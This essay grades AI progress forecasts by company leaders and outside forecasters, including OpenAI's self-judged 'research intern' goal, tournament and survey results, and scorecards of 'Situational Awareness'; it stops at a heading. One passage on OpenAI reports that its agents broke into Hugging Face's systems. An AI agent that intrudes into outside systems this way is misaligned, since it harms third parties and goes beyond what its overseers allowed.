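In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, 2025). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

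This was technically a target, since Altman called the dates internal goals and warned that OpenAI might completely fail to meet them. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the dates as predictions, and many readers took them that way. The case is worth scoring mainly because it shows what happens when a forecaster controls every step of the test.

In its announcement of success, OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced person a few days. Earlier accounts were looser and in part more demanding. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, a secondary source from about March 2026, described a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small discoveries. OpenAI's definition is a fair use of the word "intern", since human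 interns also work under direction, but no one could have held the company to it a year earlier.

Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use agents:

- By mid-August 2026 the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June their total running time had been less than the humans'.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.
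- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025.
- Researchers asked for less technical help from colleagues, and one team stopped holding help sessions entirely.

The figure of 3.1 is less impressive than it sounds, because a single agent running around the clock for each researcher adds up to three eight-hour workdays every day. The measure also counts time whether or not the agent achieves anything. As eWeek points out, it shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments may also have increased because OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, as the company acknowledges.

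Success rates are closer to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates rose at several levels of difficulty. But the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those may well have been the harder ones.

The agents also needed help. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition covers tasks of a few days. Suppose that a three-day task is like four such tasks in a row, each with at most an even chance of needing no help. Then at most

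0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

of successful three-day tasks would run without any intervention. The assumption is crude, because the parts of a real project depend on each other, but OpenAI itself found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. None of this contradicts its claim, which allows for human direction. It does mean that the "intern" rarely works for days on its own.

OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. It divided its agents' output among six phases of research, from choosing a question to communicating the answer. Use of the agents grew in every phase, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total.

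The sharpest criticism came a day after the announcement, when Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) noted that OpenAI had itself set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. It also pointed to three qualifications in the definition: the tasks are well defined, a human is in charge, and the work amounts to a few days rather than months.

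### How a company can meet its own target

A company can influence a forecast about its own systems in two ways. It can work on the predicted event, which makes the forecast easier to meet, although the event still has to happen. It can also choose the measure, which makes a favourable verdict more likely but makes it doubtful whether the event happened at all.

OpenAI had a lot of control over the resources it put toward its own forecast. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline* cites an MIT Technology Review report that the company had refocused its entire research operation on an automated researcher. Hassabis could likewise decide how many people and computers to use on Go. But DeepMind also had to beat Lee Sedol, who would have defeated a weak program however much the company wanted to win, while OpenAI had no opponent to beat in building its research intern.

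The four forecasts differ in how much of the second kind of influence the companies had. A company that reports a false SWE-bench score risks exposure, because others can run the tasks. It has even less room to misreport a contest result when the organisers' software judges the programs. The company itself counts the share of merged code, but the unit is clear enough for insiders to dispute the figure, as some of Redwood's contacts apparently did. For the research intern forecast, OpenAI also chose the unit.

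Self-reported results are still evidence, but some parts deserve more trust than others. OpenAI had no reason to invent its finding that people intervened in over half of its agents' successful tasks, since this finding weakens its case. It also admitted that its measurements were preliminary and that counts of code are hard to relate to research progress. Redwood similarly believes precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, because many people at the company would notice a falsehood, but gives little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks.

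OpenAI's announcement suggests that by September 2026 its researchers relied heavily on agents that could do useful research tasks with supervision, which was new that year. It does not establish that the agents could reliably do several days of work, because the company quoted no success rate for tasks of that length and let nobody else test the agents. The goal counts as met by OpenAI's definition, with a timing error of zero, but this is weak evidence of how well OpenAI can forecast.

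The same control can also make a company miss a target. In July and August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It then restricted work on its newest model, Astra, which cut computing for models of that class by a further 59.2% in a week, though researchers moved most of the spare capacity to other models. On the weekend of the intern announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the company follows his advice and misses that date, the delay will be due at least as much to a decision about safety as to a wrong forecast of what AI can do.

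## Did outside forecasters do better than industry leaders?

Outside forecasters and company leaders rarely predicted the same events, and where they did, neither group was consistently more accurate. The outside forecasts come from tournaments and surveys, in which the organisers write the questions in advance and everyone faces the same deadline and resolution criterion, whereas OpenAI judged its own research intern. The outside forecasters were far too cautious about AI in 2022 and much closer about 2025.

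### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Eighty of them were *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments on world politics, and the other 89 were experts. The participants gave their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

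By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. On four AI tests, models did much better than most participants had expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
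| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability for something that happened is not necessarily a mistake. Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and checking this takes many events. An event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 cases, and the olympiad result could have been one of those times.

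Four surprises are harder to excuse. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would make the chance of all four

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' figures give about 1 in 500. But the results were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised all the scores together. At the other extreme, if the four results could only happen together, the chance of all four would be that of the least likely one, 2.3% or 8.6%. The evidence against the superforecasters' calibration is therefore much weaker than 1 in 32,000 suggests, though still considerable.

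The same probabilities are more useful for comparing two groups that answered the same question. Measured in bits, as in Christiano's olympiad bet, the experts beat the superforecasters by

log₂(8.6 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 1.9 bits

on the olympiad and by about 6 bits on the four tests together. On AI, then, knowing the subject helped more than a good record of forecasting politics.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so some of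 their success with AI may reflect a general optimism about technology.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. For example, a forecast of no nuclear attack is right almost every year. A trend line would not necessarily have given the right date for an AI breakthrough. Two people who extrapolated progress in Go reached dates more than twenty years apart.

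The tournament's errors on AI fit an earlier pattern. Steinhardt, the academic who had asked Wei for his forecast, compared forecasts with benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes him as saying that the result on MATH was in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters were still too cautious. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, 2023) found that most experts had not expected the progress of 2022 and 2023 either, and urged them to write down forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

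### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey that asked for predictions about AI in 2025. Epoch AI later analysed the answers of its 421 respondents, most of whom found it through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. They were not typical outsiders. About 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some may have worked at AI companies.

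Respondents could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column gives the share of these intervals that contained it.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
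| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Respondents' median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench Verified, and too low for OSWorld and Cybench, where they were off by 20 points. Some respondents had thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking.

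Across the seven questions, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the result, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. This is better evidence than the four probabilities from the tournament, but weaker than 906 independent tests would be, because the intervals were checked against only seven results, one per question.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly due to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish. According to Epoch, the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the two groups' errors partly cancelled out.

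Revenue was the largest miss. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth in the median forecast to the correct figure gives

6.4 × (16 ÷ 4.7) ≈ $21.8 billion

which is still $8.6 billion short. The old figure therefore explains less than half of the error. The rest came from growth, which was almost fivefold in a year. Epoch points out that these respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anybody else, and they still underestimated how much customers would pay.

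Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, although the median probability was only 30%. OpenAI removed the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody can score that forecast.

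### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts from the same people every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel's expert medians are therefore partly industry forecasts.

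In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

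This is less dramatic because the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the institute asked the question, the four best models could each solve one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The forecast was still far too low, but each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so the five-year error depends on very few problems.

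The panel also forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases it on more than a hundred software tasks. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply the curve falls. The 80% time horizon, the length at which p is 0.8, can be much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.58, which makes the curve very flat. A model on that curve would fail one in five tasks that take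 a person 27 minutes but complete about 43% of those that take eight hours.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast with almost eight months left in the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

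No higher value seems to have followed. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam still had Mythos Preview at the top of the chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He put it at 4 hours, which would exceed all three medians, but the institute's figure is more precise. The lack of a higher value is weak evidence about newer models, because METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure them. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with a range of 5 to 66 hours for its 50% horizon. The experts' forecast could appear correct only because nobody measured the models that would have beaten it.

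In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. By early March, this already seemed to her "clearly too conservative" (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had no measured horizon above 24 hours at that point, so this was her judgement about the trend rather than a resolved forecast.

### Outsiders who expected too much

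Not every outside forecaster was too cautious. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply within about two years. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been a researcher at OpenAI but had left, so he counts as an outside forecaster. The authors later graded their scenario against what had happened in 2025 and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of its pace. If that ratio held, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take

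24 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months

and would come in about May 2028 instead of April 2027.

The scenario describes one fast path in detail, and Eli Lifland, another of its authors, had a median date of around 2031 for human-level AI, according to Epoch. Scoring every date in the story as a prediction would therefore exaggerate how optimistic the authors were. They also recorded separate forecasts for 2025 and found the exercise useful enough to repeat, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains.

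Despite the slow pace of 2025, the authors stopped moving their dates later. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, the AI Futures Project reported. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened the group's timelines a little more.

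The main evidence for a faster pace in 2026 comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

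If both assessments are right, the scenario predicted progress that was too fast for 2025 and, on this measure, too slow for 2026. But outsiders can't check the second assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Naam thinks the scenario is still far too fast. Using data OpenAI and Google published about their own work, he calculates that models complete 80% of real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that the original scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. His comparison is harsh, because the scenario used METR-style task lengths and its authors expected real work to be harder. It still matters to anyone who treats a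 forecast of benchmark performance as a forecast of useful work.

Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus also seem to have expected too much. Between 2025 and 2026 they moved their date for "weakly general AI" later, and in July 2026 the site's question list showed August 2028. The question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a Turing test and learn an old video game from limited play. The earlier date was too optimistic if the newer one is more accurate, but neither can be scored until the question resolves. Forecasters may also have moved the date because they doubted that anyone would run such an unusual combination of tests, even if models could pass them.

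### Did leaders and outsiders answer the same question?

The closest comparison is on SWE-bench Verified. Amodei forecast a score of about 90% by November 2025. AI Digest's respondents began answering about a month after he made that forecast, and theirs had a deadline of 31 December. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%, so Amodei's forecast was nine points too high and the median respondent's was seven points too high. But many respondents had seen o3's score of 71.7%, while Amodei had started from about 50%. Allowing for that advantage, the two forecasts were about equally accurate.

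Forecasters on Metaculus came closer on the same question. In February 2025, their forecast in Metaculus' *AI survey* was 77.3%, less than four points too low. But only four people had contributed to it, and it had moved by 12 points in a week. On FrontierMath, five forecasters predicted 14%, far below the 40.7% that models achieved.

The two other near-matches involve the leaders of Harmonic, whose guesses about mathematics survive only in a rough transcript.

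| Event | Industry forecast | Outside or mixed forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in late 2025 | Amodei: about 90% | AI Digest survey: 88%; Metaculus: 77.3% | 80.9% at the end of the year |
| IMO gold | Harmonic's leaders: 2025, "maybe 2024" | Tournament: 2.3% and 8.6% by 2025 | July 2025 |
| A Millennium Prize Problem | Harmonic's leaders: solved in 2028 or 2029 | LEAP experts: 60% chance of substantial AI help with a solution by 2040 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

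Harmonic's leaders were clearly closer on both mathematical events. The panel's criterion for the second event was easier to meet, because AI only had to help substantially with a solution. The panel's experts also disagreed widely. The most confident quarter gave a probability of at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. If a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it, both forecasts are still open.

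The olympiad comparison is less fair to the outsiders. The tournament's participants answered in 2022, while the undated Harmonic conversation may have happened a year or more later, when language models were much better. Wei's doubts after he joined OpenAI also show that people in the industry did not generally expect gold in 2025.

Forecasts of human-level AI attract the most attention but are the hardest to compare. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Amodei as expecting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Altman thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive before January 2029, and Hassabis gave five to ten years from August 2025. The panel's median expert predicted 2050, but for a different event. An AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times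 the cost of human labour, and most panellists would have to agree that it did.

The 2050 date also assumes that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. An even chance overall is the point where the conditional probability reaches

0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%

The experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their unconditional date would be in the late 2050s. Some of the roughly thirty-year gap between Amodei and the panel is real disagreement, but nobody can tell how much comes from the stricter definition.

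The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after readers pointed out that the survey had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert would have answered 23% whether they were certain of that share or only thought it likely, so the figure was not the probability of the scenario.

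The panel's 76 industry respondents may offer a better comparison, because they answer the same questions on the same day as everyone else. In the first three rounds, the institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the 5% threshold it used. The institute concluded that industry professionals and economists largely expect the same future, though with groups this small it could have missed moderate differences. If it is right, the boldest forecasts are typical of AI company leaders but not of the industry's wider workforce.

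The panel is due to run until 2028. As its questions resolve, the institute can score industry respondents against the others without adjusting for different wording or deadlines. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis made their forecasts in essays, interviews and posts, so the institute can't score them this way unless they also answer the panel's questions.

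## What does a fair scorecard need, and what does one show?

Anyone scoring company leaders' public statements has to collect them, decide what each one meant and grade it. Two honest people can get very different hit rates from the same statements.

### Rules to settle before grading

A few choices cause most of the disagreement, and a fair scorecard makes them before anyone counts the results:

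- Choose the forecasts without looking at the outcomes. One way is to pick the sources first, such as every interview that five chief executives gave in 2024.
- Keep every dated forecast from each source, including the dull ones and those in footnotes.
- Take the resolution criterion from the original words, not from a headline or a later explanation.
- Split a statement that makes several claims, and grade each claim separately.
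- Record the timing error as well as the verdict, so that "five months late" and "never" don't look the same.
- Keep forecasts that have not yet come due on a separate list.

Choosing forecasts blindly is hard because anyone who collects them about Go or chatbots already knows what happened. Including every forecast from a source helps, since the collector can't drop the embarrassing ones.

A fair scorecard grades each prediction separately, because an average can hide that one was too cautious and another far too optimistic. In a review of its own predictions, *AI 2027* scored one category at 80% of the predicted pace. One author explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was an average of two predictions, about AI companies' revenue and their market value. Market value had been moving at 44% of the predicted pace, so if this was a simple average, revenue must have been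 moving at 116%.

### How a list can decide its own result

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has an unusually complete record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the authors grade in the following edition. Of the 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

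A companion page, *The Calls We Got Right* (2026), describes 11 of these predictions, ten hits and one partial hit. Anyone who saw only those 11 would calculate a strict hit rate of 91%. The page also gives the full record, but somebody copying the list into an article could easily leave that out. A critic could instead copy only the 23 misses and get 0%. Neither figure would measure the forecasters' skill, because the person making the list decided the result by choosing what to include.

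Most lists are less extreme, but a mild preference can still distort the result. Suppose that a share h of all forecasts came true, and that a true forecast is r times as likely as a false one to end up on the list. Then

share of true forecasts on the list = rh ÷ (rh + 1 − h)

If 30% of forecasts came true and people are four times as likely to remember those as the failures, a list compiled from memory will show a success rate of about 63% (1.2 ÷ 1.9). If they are four times as likely to remember the failures, it will show about 10%. Both kinds of list exist for AI, since companies retell their successes and critics collect the companies' mistakes.

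### How strict are the State of AI Report's grades?

Benaich's record is an example of a scorecard whose authors keep every prediction, never edit the original wording, and publish a reason for each verdict. But he is an outside forecaster, so his record can't show how well AI companies predict their own progress.

They also grade themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. That advice has become more important, because 5 of the latest 10 predictions were partial hits, compared with 8 of the first 59. The hit rate for the latest 10 is 20% if partial hits count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. For the whole record, the rates are 48% and 67%.

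One of the partial hits should not have a grade yet. The authors predicted that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition did spread, but they graded the prediction before the November vote. Listing it as unresolved would be more accurate than giving it half credit, though it would barely change the overall rate.

A few of the hits look generously scored. The authors predicted that more than $100 million would go to "dedicated AI alignment organisations" within a year, and they counted $450 million raised by Anthropic, which also builds and sells AI models. They also predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper written by an AI. The paper they counted scored high enough in a workshop's review to be accepted, but its creators withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

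Other grades may be harsh, because each prediction has only a year to come true. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls, a timing error of about +3 years. They say most of their misses were like this, wrong more about the date than the direction.

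The report's predictions were more accurate on technology than on politics and deals. With half credit, they scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The last two scores are based on only four predictions each, so changing one verdict could move either score by up to 25 percentage points.

It is also hard to say whether a 48% hit rate is good. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of their predictions concern unusual events. Their objection is reasonable, but they didn't give probabilities for their predictions. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if informed people had given the events a 20% chance, and ordinary if they had given them a 50% chance.

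### Eric Schmidt's two predictions in one breath

Speaking for the industry at the AI + Biotechnology Summit in Washington on 10 April 2025, former Google head Eric Schmidt said, "in one year, the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers," according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. A transcript on the web page *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* has "within one year" and includes his prediction that, in the same year, there would be AI mathematicians at the "tippy top of graduate math programs".

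Newspapers reported a stronger version of the mathematics half of Schmidt's prediction. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* reported that AI would surpass top human talent in fields like mathematics. Schmidt had compared it only with the best graduate students, so a fair scorecard should use that comparison.

The prediction about programmers failed, because companies still employed large numbers of them in April 2026. "Replaced" could also mean that AI would write most of the code while people kept their jobs, but early that year AI wrote only about half of it even at Google. Schmidt told the audience that AI was writing 10 to 20% of the code in the research programmes of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was predicting an enormous change in twelve months.

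The prediction about mathematics was much closer. By the deadline, AI had won gold-level scores at the olympiad, but that is a contest for school students. In February 2026 publicly available models solved two of the ten research problems in First Proof. This sounds poor for a top graduate student, but the problems came from several specialities, and few students could have solved many outside their own. OpenAI's model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, which would have been an outstanding result for any student:

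timing error = May 2026 − April 2026 ≈ +0.1 years

The verdict is therefore disputed, somewhere between on time and slightly late.

Schmidt's forecast is wrong if graded as one statement, because half of it failed. Grading this way is unfair to people who predict more in one sentence, because two independent predictions, each with a 70% chance of coming true, will both come true only 49% of the time. An admirer could also quote only the half about mathematics, and a critic only the half about programmers.

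Schmidt counts as an outside forecaster because he had left Google's leadership years earlier and was running a rocket company when he spoke. But he claimed to be reporting the industry's view, which he jokingly called the "San Francisco Consensus". He had also made the opposite mistake. *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt* (Hackett, 2017) quotes him admitting that he had been sceptical about AI while leading Google and was "proven completely wrong".

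### Grading "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay about the coming decade of AI, in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring, so he was an outside forecaster who had recent knowledge of the company. Fortune (2026) reported that he has since built a multibillion-dollar hedge fund on the essay's principles.

For AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), a group of friends spent two and a half months reading the essay and discussed its predictions without grading them. In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's Claude compare the main claims with evidence from the web, then had Google's Gemini criticise the result. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rated three of eight claims on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that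 the claims about technology and infrastructure had mostly held up, but those about politics mostly had not.

The three reviews from 2026 agree that investment in AI infrastructure grew at least as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviews are not fully independent. The two-year scorecard takes one of its revenue figures from Harris and its verdict on computing power from an earlier audit. The scorecard and Harris also both relied on Claude to gather evidence. An "on track" rating means that the evidence so far fits the forecast, but the forecast may still fail, so the rating is not the same as a hit.

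The two-year scorecard handles unresolved forecasts better than the others because it states in advance what would change each verdict. For example, the author will grade "AGI by 2027" as wrong if no system has automated a meaningful fraction of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028. The author admits that "meaningful" still needs a definition and asked readers to suggest one before the deadline.

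The only claim the scorecard marked "wrong" was that openly available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. It put those models only three to six months behind the best private ones. A reader objected that they were still far behind and that investors clearly expected private models to keep an advantage. The author replied that "fade" and "no lasting advantage" are different claims, and that the first is wrong even if the second is still open. The splitting rule would have separated the two claims from the start.

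In May 2026 Dubach counted eight technology and infrastructure predictions as confirmed and eight others as falsified. The later version improves on this by dropping the tally and calling the political verdict provisional, because some of the predictions have until 2028 or the end of the decade to come true.

Dubach's list also includes statements that weren't forecasts. Aschenbrenner asked whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, and meant that the answer should be no. When American companies later agreed to build large data centres there, Dubach credited him with foresight, although warning against something isn't the same as predicting it. Dubach also counts some political statements as failed predictions, even though Aschenbrenner was partly saying what the government should do.

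### One revenue forecast, three verdicts

The reviewers also disagree about revenue, partly because they graded different sentences. Aschenbrenner (2024) asked when a single big technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would reach a $100 billion *run rate* from AI, meaning AI revenue that would total $100 billion over a year at its current pace. He assumed $10 billion in early 2025, "very naively" extended a trend of doubling every six months, and got mid-2026. In another passage, quoted by AGI Friday, he expected AI to "drive $100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies" by 2025 or 2026, which could mean $100 billion for each company or for all of them combined.

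His date doesn't quite follow from his own assumptions. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion takes

6 × log₂(100 ÷ 10) ≈ 20 months

which leads from early 2025 to the autumn of 2026.

Harris found that the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion, and so judged revenue to be behind the forecast. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad, especially before the deadline. A company on Aschenbrenner's curve would have had only about $40 billion in early 2026, so a single company earning $60 billion would have been ahead. But the two-year scorecard gives about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic that spring, both behind the curve. The scorecard describes revenue as behind schedule but doesn't grade it, so its total omits a clear shortfall.

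The AI Prophecy Index, an AI-assisted scorecard, reworded the forecast as "Major tech companies will reach $100B+ in annual AI revenue by mid-2026". It cited as evidence the total revenue of Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses, which also sell storage and ordinary computing. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, passed $100 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Reports Strong Q4 as Azure Crosses $100 Billion, Revenue Rises 18%* (2026).

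| What the forecast requires | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One big technology company at a $100 billion AI run rate by mid-2026 | No company is known to have reached it | Missed |
| AI companies together at a $100 billion run rate in 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI together, by October | Met |
| One company with $100 billion in cloud revenue by mid-2026 | Azure, including revenue that has nothing to do with AI | Met, but a different forecast |

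The first row is closest to the dated forecast, so the forecast missed. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Aschenbrenner's curve passes $81 billion 18 months after early 2025, so Anthropic was one to four months behind it. Anthropic isn't one of the large companies he had in mind, but the timing error shows that his estimate of how fast AI revenue could grow was close, which the verdict leaves out.

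Even these figures depend on the measure. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, citing the Financial Times. Annualized, that is $67 billion, well below the October run rate because revenue was still growing. Estimates for OpenAI differ even more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion, while Axios had reported nearly $70 billion a few weeks earlier. With either estimate, the two companies' combined annualized revenue is above $100 billion.

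One of the essay's footnotes contains a forecast that is easier to score. Aschenbrenner wrote that analysts expected the chipmaker Nvidia to have revenue of perhaps $120 to $130 billion in 2025, but that it would obviously exceed $200 billion. Nvidia's accounts for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 show that it did. The two-year scorecard omits this forecast, although it gave a number and a date, and Nvidia published the result.

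### Misses that belong on the list

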